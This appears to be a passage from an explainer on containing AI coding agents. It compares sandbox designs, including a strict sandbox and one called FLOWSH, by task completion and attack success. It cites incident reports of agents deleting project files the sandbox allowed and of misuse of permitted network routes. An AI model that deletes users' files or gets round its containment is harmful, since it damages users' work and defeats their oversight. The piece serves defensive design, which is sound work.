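|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 94.1% | 77.9% | 100% |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 64.8% | 7.7% |
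| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 2.2% | 0% |
| FLOWSH | 58.8% | 61.8% | 0% |

The strict sandbox stopped every attack but made the agent almost useless in a terminal, because it could not write files. FLOWSH was just as safe and allowed far more work, since its limits depend on what a command has already read. With an ideal approver available, it completed 88.2% of the office tasks and asked for approval about once per completed task.

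Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure it for each new capability. Of the 290 incident reports behind YoloFS, 41 involved a sandbox that suited the work poorly. Some sandboxes blocked tests and builds, and repeated offers to run commands without the sandbox encouraged people to turn it off. An agent could still delete any project file the sandbox let it change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic had to revise its designs after failures, including misuse of permitted network routes.

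A sandbox works best for blocking access to things the agent never needs, while a trial run suits changes the agent needs to make but the user may not want. Ana's build needs neither her login keys nor the internet. If the sandbox blocks both, she mainly has to judge the price in `products.csv`.
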